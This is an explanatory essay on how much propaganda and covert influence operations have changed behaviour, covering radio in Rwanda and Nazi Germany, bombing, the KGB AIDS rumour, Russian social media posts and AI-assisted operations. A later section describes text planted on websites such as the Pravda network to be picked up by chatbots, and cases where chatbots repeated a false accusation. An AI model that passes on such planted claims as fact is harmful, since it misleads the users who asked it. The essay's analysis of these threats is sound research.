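Governments that controlled a country's main source of news could repeat one message for months or years with little contradiction. Economists have measured what some of these governments achieved, mostly by studying radio. A radio signal often reaches one village but not the next for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a hill in the way, so researchers can compare similar places that could and couldn't hear a message.

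### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Broadcasters on Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) urged them on, calling Tutsis cockroaches and claiming that Hutus had to kill them in self-defence. Hutu extremists had founded the station in 1993, and it spoke for the government after extremists took power in April 1994. Newspapers seldom reached the countryside, so radio was most people's only source of news.

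Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence the station caused. RTLM had one transmitter on a mountain in the north-west and another in the capital, Kigali. Its founders probably chose these places to reach sympathetic listeners, so a simple comparison of areas with good and bad reception would mislead. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages within the same commune, a district of about ten villages, and adjusted for each village's distance from the transmitter, altitude and hilliness. The remaining differences in reception depend largely on whether a hill happens to stand between the village and the transmitter.

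To measure violence, he counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted. About 77,000 cases were for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 were against civilians who belonged to no armed group. In the 1,065 villages with usable data, full radio coverage raised the number of people prosecuted by 62 to 69% compared with no coverage. This implies that RTLM caused about 51,000 people across the whole country to take part, or 10% of all those prosecuted.

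The broadcasts had a much larger effect on militias, accounting for 29% of their members, and most of this effect was indirect. Reception in a militia member's own village accounts for about 6,000 of these members, and reception in villages up to 10 kilometres away for about 16,000. Killers interviewed after the genocide described militiamen driving in from neighbouring areas to lead the bigger attacks. The broadcasts seem to have influenced some local leaders, who then recruited others in person. Violence by civilians outside the militias did not spread between villages in this way.

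Coverage by the state station, Radio Rwanda, which broadcast much less extreme material, had no detectable effect on prosecutions, so access to radio in general can't explain the result.

The main doubt is about the data. Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of violence, and if militias killed more witnesses where people could hear RTLM, the estimate is too low. Nobody recorded how many people listened in each village, so the study uses software predictions of where a normal receiver would have worked. The 10% estimate also holds only if the organisers would not have found another way to spread their message without RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott mentions a figure of 50,000 deaths, but it is based on the assumption that deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, which he calls speculative.

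The political scientist Scott Straus argues in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that radio mattered much less than most people believe. He condensed the paper from his 2007 article, so he was responding to popular accounts of a "radio machete", not to the later estimate. He points out that most of the killing happened in the first month, while the surviving recordings become consistently violent only from mid-May. That evidence is thin, because only four of the 34 transcripts he analysed are known to come from the first month.

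His interviews are more informative. In 2002 he surveyed 210 perpetrators in 15 prisons. When he asked whether radio had led them to take part, 15% of the 176 who answered said yes, and none of the 210 named radio as the most important reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face, often at home, at a market or in a bar. Prisoners have a motive to blame a radio station, which makes the low figure more believable. But the interviews could miss radio's indirect influence, because a man might not know that the neighbour who recruited him had been listening to RTLM.

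Straus also doubted that the station reached much of the countryside, partly because a technician had testified in court that its mountain transmitter was weaker than the 100-watt one in Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott used a figure of 1,000 watts for the mountain transmitter, from a Rwandan government agency. If that figure is right, many more villages could hear RTLM than Straus assumed.

The two accounts are otherwise fairly easy to reconcile. Straus concludes that radio had a marginal but real effect because it encouraged some hardliners and showed everyone who was in power. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10% leaves 90% of participation to other causes, and the recruitment Straus describes could have produced the spread between villages that Yanagizawa-Drott measured. The 10% amounts to 51,000 people, so whether it counts as marginal depends partly on how the word is defined.

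RTLM also let Hutus know that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that it would treat anyone who refused to help as an accomplice of the enemy. People had good reason to believe the threat, because militias and soldiers killed thousands of moderate Hutus. By the definitions used here, the threat was coercion and the false claims about Tutsi plots were manipulation, so neither counts as persuasion. We can't tell from data on radio coverage how much each contributed.

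The commander of the United Nations force in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, asked other countries to jam RTLM. The US Department of Defense estimated that this would cost about $4 million, and the American government decided against it, partly out of concern for free speech and Rwanda's sovereignty. If jamming had prevented all the participation that Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to the station, it would have cost less than $80 per perpetrator.

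### German radio before and after Hitler

Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that his party could not have taken power without radio. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, tested that claim using two abrupt changes in the political content of German radio. Until 1929 it was mostly apolitical. The governments of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, then began to broadcast news that favoured them and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. The second change came after President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Hitler had never been on the radio before, but he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March.

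Adena and colleagues compared how the Nazi vote changed in more than 900 districts with stronger and weaker signals. If districts with good reception had simply disliked the Nazis for some other reason, that dislike should not have turned into extra support as soon as the Nazis took over the microphones. But the effect did change direction:

| Election | Who controlled radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio | Persuasion rate |
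|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% | 36.8% |
| March 1933 | Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% | 9.8% |

The persuasion rates assume that four voters listened to each registered radio. They don't show that democrats were better at propaganda than Goebbels, because talking voters out of supporting a party is easier than winning their votes for one, and the Nazis had only five weeks. The Nazis also aimed their campaign at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

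Hitler gained control of radio only by becoming chancellor, which counts against Goebbels's claim. Once he had it, radio supplied about a quarter of the party's gain since the election of November 1932. That could have made the difference to the government's majority. The Nazis and their coalition partner, which won 8.0%, together took 51.9% of the vote. Without radio they would have had 49.0%, if the partner's share had stayed the same. But the government also arrested Communist leaders and restricted the press, and its supporters attacked Social Democratic meetings. The Enabling Act, which let Hitler make laws without parliament, needed two-thirds of the votes cast by deputies. The government got them with the help of the Centre Party and by keeping the Communist deputies away.

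Radio also helped the Nazis recruit. Adena and colleagues estimate that it accounts for 58% of the people who joined the party between February and May 1933. Some of them may have joined more out of ambition than conviction, after hearing on the radio that the Nazis now handed out the jobs.

### Where Nazi propaganda backfired

Election results after 1933 are a poor measure of what Germans thought. Adena and colleagues instead counted the Jews deported from each city before 1942, when many deportations still began with a denunciation by neighbours, and the antisemitic letters that residents sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, there were 21% more deportations and 22% more letters.

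These averages combine opposite reactions to radio. Adena and colleagues compared cities where residents had attacked Jews during the Black Death with cities that had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century but no such attacks. Earlier research had linked these medieval pogroms to antisemitism in the same places in the 1920s and 1930s. In cities with a pogrom, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the national average. In cities without one, a signal one standard deviation stronger *reduced* deportations by 28% and letters by 45%.

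Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the broadcasts were false thought worse of the government that made them. Some may then have become less willing to denounce Jews, or more willing to hide them. The result is also evidence of how the propaganda worked elsewhere. If broadcasts had only let antisemites know that nobody would punish them, they should not have reduced denunciations anywhere, so they must have changed some people's opinions, in one direction or the other.

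Radio had no clear effect on which synagogues the Nazis attacked in the pogrom of November 1938. Party officials planned and largely carried out those attacks, so they didn't need to persuade local residents first.

Germany is flatter than Rwanda, so hills alone did not create enough variation in radio reception, and Adena and colleagues also had to use distance from the transmitters. The transmitters stood in or near big cities, where people differ from those in the country in many ways that affect how they vote. The researchers adjusted for population and distance to the nearest large city, and they found no link between reception and the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio had no political content. These checks make the election results fairly convincing. The backfire result is less secure, because it comes from a subset of cities and uses events from nearly six centuries earlier to measure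 what people believed in the 1930s.

### Bombing in Vietnam

Armies also use force to change minds. In the Vietnam War, the United States dropped about twice the tonnage of explosives used in all of the Second World War. Some strategists hoped the bombing would convince villagers that the South Vietnamese government would win and that they should cooperate with it. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) found that the bombing made villagers less likely to cooperate with the government.

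It is hard to tell whether bombing causes an insurgency to grow, because air forces bomb places where it is already growing. Dell and Querubin got around this problem using the American military's security ratings of hamlets. A computer gave each hamlet a score between 1 and 5 based on the answers to 169 questions, but printed only the nearest whole number. Planners therefore saw a hamlet with a score of 2.49 as a 2 and one with 2.51 as a 3, although the two were practically identical. Hamlets just below a cut-off were more likely to be bombed, so comparing them with hamlets just above it isolates the effect of the bombing.

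The table gives the estimated effect of the average amount of bombing, compared with none:

| Outcome | Average | Effect of bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Village has a squad of communist guerrillas | 38% | +27 points |
| Village government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| All posts on the village committee are filled | 84% | −21 |
| Residents have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |
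| Households take part in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

Bombing also made it 9 percentage points more likely that the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, would attack local forces, officials or civilians. Dell and Querubin think this happened because insurgents were hard to find, so bombs often hit civilians, and angry survivors and relatives joined the insurgents. Few people moved to the cities, where some planners had hoped the government could control them more easily.

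The cut-offs changed the amount of bombing only modestly, so the estimates are imprecise. The effect on civic groups, for example, has a margin of error of about 13 points, as large as the effect itself. The findings also concern bombs that fell near villages during a guerrilla war, so they provide little evidence about attacks on an army in open country. The war ended in 1975 when North Vietnam's regular army captured Saigon with tanks, so South Vietnam's government might have lost even if it had won over every village.

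Dell and Querubin then compared two ways of fighting the insurgents. The US Marines commanded the northernmost military region and the Army the one next to it. The Marines placed small units in villages and paid for development projects, an approach often called "hearts and minds". The Army relied on raids backed by heavy firepower. Among hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary, those on the Marines' side had fewer Viet Cong attacks and were less likely to have a Viet Cong presence. People there also had a better opinion of the United States and of South Vietnamese officials.

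The boundary followed an old provincial border, and before the Marines arrived the Viet Cong had attacked both sides about equally often. Soldiers in the two services scored similarly on the military's aptitude test. But the services differed in other ways, such as how long officers stayed in combat posts, and one of these might explain part of the result.

This comparison shows that less destructive force, combined with aid, worked better than more destructive force. The Marines were heavily armed, and they offered villagers protection, schools and health care. The comparison is sometimes taken as evidence that persuasion is more powerful than force, but it doesn't show what leaflets or broadcasts could have achieved.

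### Bombs and the BBC in Nazi Germany

Germany in the Second World War allows a closer comparison, because the Allies both bombed it and broadcast to it. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2021) asked in *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* whether either turned Germans against the Nazi government. They used court records of 640 resistance cases with about 2,000 defendants. According to VoxEU's *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale during WWII*, they combined these records with the location of BBC transmitters and the monthly volume of bombing in 1,024 places. Resistance was markedly more likely where bombing was heavier and where people could hear the BBC more clearly.

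Allied commanders chose their targets deliberately, so *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* uses the weather to separate the effect of bombing from the reasons for it. Cloud cover affected which towns were bombed but did not depend on what their residents thought of Hitler. Fighter pilots whose home cities had been bombed also fought with less motivation, which suggests that the raids affected supporters of the war as well as people already opposed to it.

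Trials are a doubtful measure of resistance, because the secret police may have searched harder for traitors in towns that had just been bombed. The two thousand defendants were also fewer than one German in 30,000, so even a large percentage increase involved very few people. The government responded with more repression, and from 1943 it sent all resistance cases to the People's Court, which it had staffed with Nazi judges. There was no revolution, and Hitler's rule ended only when Allied armies occupied the country.

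In both Germany and South Vietnam, bombing turned people against the government that ruled them. That helped the Allies, who were fighting the Nazis, but hurt the United States, which was supporting the South Vietnamese government. People may blame whoever has failed to protect them. Two wars are too few to make that a rule, though, and the Vietnamese diplomat Tran Quang Co, whom Dell and Querubin quote, thought that American bombing had united his people behind the communist leader Ho Chi Minh.

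### Calling fighters home

Radio can also persuade fighters to leave an army. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that Joseph Kony founded in northern Uganda in the 1980s, filled its ranks largely by abducting children. It later operated in several neighbouring countries. Local stations broadcast appeals in which former fighters and relatives urged those still in the group to come home and explained how to surrender safely. Commanders had often told their fighters that the Ugandan army would kill them if they left, so hearing a friend who had gone home alive gave them evidence that they could survive leaving.

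In *The Reach of Radio* (2020), Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes studied these appeals. Like Yanagizawa-Drott, they used differences in reception caused by the terrain, but they also followed the same areas over time as stations changed how much they broadcast. More messaging led to more defections and to fewer deaths, attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces. The effect varied with changes in local incomes, which suggests that fighters weighed what they heard against what they could gain by staying.

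This is probably the clearest historical case of words reducing violence, and much of it was persuasion in the strict sense, since the speakers gave fighters true information they could act on. Uganda also offered an amnesty to rebels who surrendered, and soldiers were pursuing those who did not. Comparing areas with better and worse reception shows that the messages added something to these pressures, but it can't show that they would have worked without them.

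### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, is the best-known comparison of force with its alternatives. It examines 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded in 53% of cases and violent ones in 26%.

Nonviolent campaigns use strikes, boycotts and mass demonstrations, which put pressure on a government whether or not they persuade it. But their organisers have to persuade many people to take part. Chenoweth and Stephan found that the average nonviolent campaign had more than 200,000 participants, about four times as many as the average violent one. People who would never pick up a rifle may be willing to stay home from work. Large crowds also include friends and relatives of soldiers, which makes it harder for a government to find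 troops who will shoot.

But nobody assigns movements at random to be violent or peaceful. People may choose peaceful protest when a government already looks weak, and take up arms when it is so brutal that protest is hopeless. Suppose the method makes no difference, and any campaign has a 64% chance of success against a weak government and a 10% chance against a strong one. If 80% of nonviolent campaigns and 30% of violent ones face weak governments, their success rates will be 53% and 26%, the same figures Chenoweth and Stephan report.

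They tried to rule this out by adjusting for factors such as how democratic and powerful each government was, and nonviolent campaigns still did better. These adjustments help, but activists often know things about their government that no dataset records, such as whether the generals are quarrelling. Two other problems may inflate the nonviolent success rate. Peaceful movements that the police crush in their first week are less likely to enter the data than small armed groups. Many campaigns that count as nonviolent also had a violent fringe, and researchers disagree about whether it helped.

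Success has become rarer since then. In a 2020 article for the *Journal of Democracy*, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. The nonviolent campaigns were on average smaller than earlier ones and relied more on street demonstrations, while governments had become better at dividing and outlasting them.

### When words did most

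Researchers mostly study broadcasts in countries where something terrible or dramatic happened, so we know less about hateful stations whose listeners did nothing. The cases tentatively suggest three conditions under which words had large effects.

The first is that listeners heard little to contradict the propaganda. In Rwanda, the effect of RTLM was about half as large where the share of Hutu heads of household with primary schooling was six percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. Yanagizawa-Drott controlled for wealth, measured by the share of homes with a cement floor, and suggests that people who could read had access to newspapers less extreme than the radio. At least 30 newspapers did not side with the government, though few reached the villages.

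German radio doesn't fit this condition perfectly. Its persuasion rate was highest in 1930, when voters could still buy Nazi and Communist newspapers and go to both parties' rallies. But neither party could reply on the radio. Persuasion may depend on whether rivals can reach the same listeners, not on whether a rival publication exists somewhere in the country.

Propaganda also had more effect when the audience was already inclined to agree. In addition to medieval pogroms, Adena and colleagues used the 1924 vote for an antisemitic party as a sign of what people believed before Nazi radio existed. They generally found no effect of radio on denunciations or letters in the quarter of places where that party had done worst. The effect was usually largest in the quarter where the party had done best. Propaganda of this kind can lead prejudiced people to act, but there is much less evidence that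 it can create the prejudice in a few years.

The BBC's wartime broadcasts to Italy fit the same pattern. *War of the Waves* compares months with more and less sunspot activity, which affects how far radio signals travel through the upper atmosphere. Better reception led to much more political violence against the German occupiers and their Fascist allies. The BBC sent the partisans coded instructions and reliable news about the fighting, which mainly helped coordinate people who already wanted to resist. The broadcasts had no lasting effect on how willing the rest of the population was to oppose the regime.

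The remaining condition, which Italy also met, is that somebody was ready to act on the message. The partisans had weapons and units before the BBC told them when to strike. Rwanda's militias had members in villages across the country, and their violence seems to have risen sharply only once a large share of a village's residents could hear RTLM. Joining an attack is safer when many others join too, so a broadcast that everyone hears at once can have more effect than the same words spoken to each person separately. Kony's fighters needed a different kind of organisation, one that would receive them when they left the bush. Germans who listened to the BBC in secret had neither an armed movement to join nor a safe place to go, and most of those who had turned against Hitler could do little but wait for the Allied armies.

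## Covert influence operations before and after language models

Germans who listened to Goebbels or the BBC knew who was speaking to them. An influence operation usually hides the sender, which helps if the audience would distrust a message from Moscow or Tehran. But operators who hide can't simply broadcast, so they need strangers to pass the message on. Historians can follow one Soviet attempt from the 1980s in detail because some of the secret files are now open.

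### How the AIDS rumour travelled

In July 1983 the *Patriot*, a small pro-Soviet newspaper in Delhi, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from a well-known American scientist. The writer said the Pentagon had created AIDS at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland, and was about to move its experiments to Pakistan. Hardly anyone noticed the letter, which historians generally attribute to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

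Two years later the KGB tried again. In September 1985, according to a telegram in the Bulgarian archives, it told its Bulgarian counterpart that it wanted foreigners to believe AIDS had come from American weapons experiments. In October the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the story and cited the *Patriot*, which made the accusation appear to come from India.

In 1986 Jakob Segal, a retired biophysicist in East Berlin, gave the rumour a scientific argument, claiming that researchers at Fort Detrick had combined a sheep virus with a human one. Copies of his paper circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe, and in October the London *Sunday Express* put the theory on its front page. Segal seems to have believed it, and historians disagree about how much East German intelligence helped him. The American government said that by the end of 1987 media in more than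 80 countries had carried the story in over 30 languages.

The theory was false. HIV descends from a chimpanzee virus, and scientists later found it in a blood sample taken in Kinshasa in 1959, before anyone could splice genes. Soviet scientists disowned the story in October 1987, after American officials refused to work with them on AIDS research while the campaign continued. Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, acknowledged the operation in 1992.

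We know much less about how the rumour affected people's beliefs. In a 1992 poll, 15% of Americans thought a government laboratory had definitely or probably created the virus on purpose. Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn reported in 2005 that more than a quarter of the 500 African Americans they surveyed believed AIDS came from a government laboratory. Men with stronger conspiracy beliefs about HIV also used condoms less consistently, so such beliefs may have led to deaths.

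But black Americans had reasons for suspicion unrelated to the KGB. From 1932 to 1972, government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, observed hundreds of black men with syphilis and withheld treatment. Some American activists suspected a government plot early in the epidemic, and the historian Douglas Selvage argues that the KGB borrowed ideas from them. Yanagizawa-Drott could compare Rwandan villages with and without radio reception, but researchers have no similar comparison group for measuring the rumour's effect in America.

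### The Russian posts of 2016

By 2016 operators no longer needed a friendly newspaper to spread their messages. Employees of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media, ran pages for Texan patriots and black activists, and got real people to attend rallies. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who also founded the Wagner mercenary group, funded the agency. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million Americans may have received the agency's posts between 2015 and 2017. The number who took notice of them must have been much smaller.

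In *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from nearly 1,500 Americans with posts from the Twitter accounts they followed. The researchers had asked the same people about politics several times during the campaign, so they could see whether answers changed more among those who received more Russian posts.

About 15 people, 1% of the sample, accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats and independents, and most of them would have voted for Donald Trump anyway. In the last month of the campaign, the average user received about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

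The study surveyed 1,500 people, enough to make a big effect unlikely but too few to detect a small one that could have decided the election. Trump won the presidency by carrying Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined total of about 78,000 votes out of nearly 14 million. Hillary Clinton would have won if some 39,000 of his voters in the right places, or about 0.3% of the total, had switched to her. The study also wasn't randomised, and it didn't cover Facebook or Instagram, where the agency had large audiences.

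It also could not measure the other half of the Russian campaign. Russian military intelligence officers stole emails from the Democratic Party and from Clinton's campaign chairman, and WikiLeaks published them. Journalists reported on the emails for weeks because they were real, so someone who never saw a Russian post could still have heard about them on the evening news. The communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued in *Cyberwar* (2018) that the hacking and the posts together probably changed the election result. Nobody has a comparison group that could settle this, but the emails had far more reach than the posts.

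### Grading operations by how far they spread

Investigators seldom know whether an operation changed anyone's mind, so many grade how far it spread. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, proposed the *Breakout Scale* for this in 2020. It runs from 1 to 6:

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays within one community on one platform | A probably Chinese operation that OpenAI named "Tech and Tariffs" |
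| 2 | It is on several platforms but stays within one community, or reaches several communities on one platform | Comments by an Iranian operation in 2026 |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | |
| 4 | Mainstream media pick it up | Articles by the same Iranian operation |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | A Russian operation in Latin America in 2026 |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The AIDS rumour, if we count the American refusal to cooperate on research |

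OpenAI graded all the examples except the last, using slightly different words for the lower categories. For instance, it describes Category 2 as activity on several platforms with little evidence that real people picked up or widely shared the content.

The scale is useful because outsiders can often see who repeated a message, but it doesn't measure persuasion. A rumour could reach Category 5 because one politician repeated it to followers who already believed it, while a private message that persuaded a general would score very low. The AIDS rumour's score of 6 is partly a sign of failure, because the policy response hurt the Soviet Union.

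### What OpenAI found

OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse of its models in February 2024. The five influence operations in its May 2024 report came from China, Iran, Israel and Russia, and mostly used AI to write posts and comments. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Tadepalli notes that some operators had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

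Operators did better when they got their work into real publications. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese actor that placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American news outlets, the first time OpenAI had seen this. Most of the fake social media accounts in later reports still attracted little attention.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider effort to suppress dissent. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) adds that Chinese operators ran thousands of fake accounts,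 partly to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms. If a platform suspends a critic because of false complaints, the operators have succeeded without persuading anyone, a kind of harm that the Breakout Scale largely misses.

OpenAI gave its first Category 5, the highest grade so far, to a Russian operation in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. The company called the operation Dark Clark, after "Mia Clark", a person the operators invented and used to run a research centre on relations between India and Latin America. The centre hired local researchers, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the centre produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research.

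The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. The operators said they had posed as education officials in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose followers massacred Poles in the Second World War. Stories matching this account appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

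AI wrote surprisingly little of this. The operators used ChatGPT mostly for reports to their superiors, in which they also took credit for things they hadn't done. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they also used it for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. So the Category 5 grade is good evidence that covert operations can still spread a story widely, but weak evidence that AI was the reason.

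The Iranian operation in the same report relied more on AI for its text. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles on the conflict with the United States, then offered them to editors under seven invented bylines. OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles at about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments got very few likes or replies. Of the 30 covert operations OpenAI had exposed by then, those that got into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

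### A company grading misuse of its own product

OpenAI has information that outsiders lack, because operators sometimes tell ChatGPT what they are planning and how they think it went. But it chooses which cases to publish, and it benefits from reporting many bans, which make it look vigilant, and low grades, which make its product look harmless. Nimmo, who invented the scale OpenAI uses for these grades, joined the company in 2024. The Category 5 grade is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't hide bad news, but outsiders can't check the chats behind any of the grades.

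OpenAI also sees only part of each operation. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that operators may use different AI models at different stages. Lautman reports that investigators found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network that Prigozhin once ran, had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. When OpenAI assessed an operation that combined public posts with attempts to trick people in private, it could grade only the public part because it had too little evidence about the rest.

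### Cheaper people

Propaganda could already persuade people before language models existed. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) asked more than 8,000 Americans whether they agreed with claims from real Russian and Iranian propaganda. About 24% of those who read nothing beforehand agreed, compared with 47% of those who read the original articles and 44% of those who read articles GPT-3 had written on the same themes. GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the originals when a person edited its instructions or removed the bad articles. AI therefore helps operators more by making propaganda cheaper to produce than by making it more persuasive.

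Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) made a rare comparison of a real influence operation before and after it adopted a language model. The Russian-linked operators of DCWeekly, a fake American news site, began using one in September 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as credible and persuasive as the old ones. The study doesn't show that more people visited the site.

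AI also makes it cheaper to maintain *personas*, the invented people behind fake accounts. The Internet Research Agency needed hundreds of employees who could pass for Americans. A model can write in many languages, keep each persona consistent with its earlier posts, and reply to strangers at any hour. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese operation that invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The personas didn't need followers of their own because the influencer had a real audience.

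Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 about "swarms" of AI accounts that coordinate, adapt to replies and create the appearance of a consensus. People who would ignore a stranger's argument may still adjust to what they think everyone believes, as Hume's guards did. Old networks were often easy to spot because hundreds of accounts posted the same sentence, but a model can give each account its own wording.

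So far the evidence for swarms comes mainly from simulations. Gian Marco Orlando and colleagues (2025) built an artificial social network and found that AI agents began to amplify each other's posts once they knew which accounts were on their side, without a human directing each step. The ordinary users were programs too, so the simulation can't show whether people would be convinced. Outside the laboratory, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, which is plausible but based on impression rather than measurement.

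### Text planted for chatbots

Operators can also publish text intended for chatbots. A chatbot might learn a false claim during training, or find it in a web search while answering a question. If it repeats the claim, the user gets it from a source they chose to ask, without seeing the account name or strange web address that might have made them suspicious.

Much of the debate concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels in dozens of languages. By one estimate, they published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone visits them, which led some researchers to suspect that they were meant for chatbots.

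In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It phrased the questions in neutral, leading and openly malicious ways. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers, and 56 of the answers linked directly to the network's articles.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure later that year. They asked four chatbots about the war and Russian politics. Of the 416 answers, only 5% repeated disinformation, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The citations came mostly in answers to questions on which reliable outlets had published little, gaps that researchers call *data voids*. On this account, chatbots cite the network because they can't find anything better, not because its millions of articles have distorted what they learned in training.

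The two results probably differ mainly because the questions did. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts invited a false answer. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would encounter propaganda. Both results fit the view that planted text works on obscure subjects and does little on well-covered ones. Both also date from 2025. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) showed that chatbots still had trouble with Russian sources.

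A new accusation creates a data void even on a famous subject. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video on X of a man who said he was a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, and falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. The real former student told Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) that he was not the man in the video. The video was probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar lie about the Democratic vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz in 2024.

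The video got more than 850,000 views in a day before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The next morning, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini chatbot and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the lie. So did Google's search summary, AI Overview, which cited pages that didn't mention the matter.

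The summary may matter most, since far more Americans read such summaries than get news from chatbots. But NewsGuard asked the questions itself, and nobody outside the companies knows how many voters saw the false answers. The answers also appeared during the first day, when few corrections were available. As the Council on Foreign Relations acknowledges, it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots. It might have posted the video for people on X and benefited from the chatbots by accident.

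Copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). A similar video about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio, used the name and photograph of a woman who had interned for him. She said every claim attributed to her was made up. The harm to her reputation doesn't depend on whether any voter believed the video.

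Companies could reduce this problem without judging anyone's politics by having chatbots warn users when a claim is new and poorly sourced. On the first morning, a chatbot could have correctly answered that no reliable source had confirmed the accusation.

### Do operations fail, or do investigators catch only the failures?

Most operations that investigators have described achieved little. Either covert influence rarely works, or the successful operations are still secret. Tadepalli takes the first view and calls the operations in OpenAI's reports "hilariously" ineffective. But he relies on the first of those reports, from 2024, and leaves out the Category 5 grade that OpenAI gave a month before he wrote.

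Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, gives reasons to take the second view seriously. Careful operators have good reason to run an open model on a private computer, because this leaves no record with an AI company. OpenAI's reports cover only operators who planned secret work on an American company's servers. To Olejnik's knowledge, no government agency or platform systematically looks for large operations that rely heavily on AI.

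We can learn little from the share of failures among known operations until we know how investigators find them. Suppose that ten of 100 operations, or 10%, find a real audience. If investigators catch half of the 90 failures but only one of the ten successes, 2% of the known cases will be successes. If they catch the same number of failures but nine of the successes, because a story that everyone repeats also attracts investigators, the figure will be 17%.

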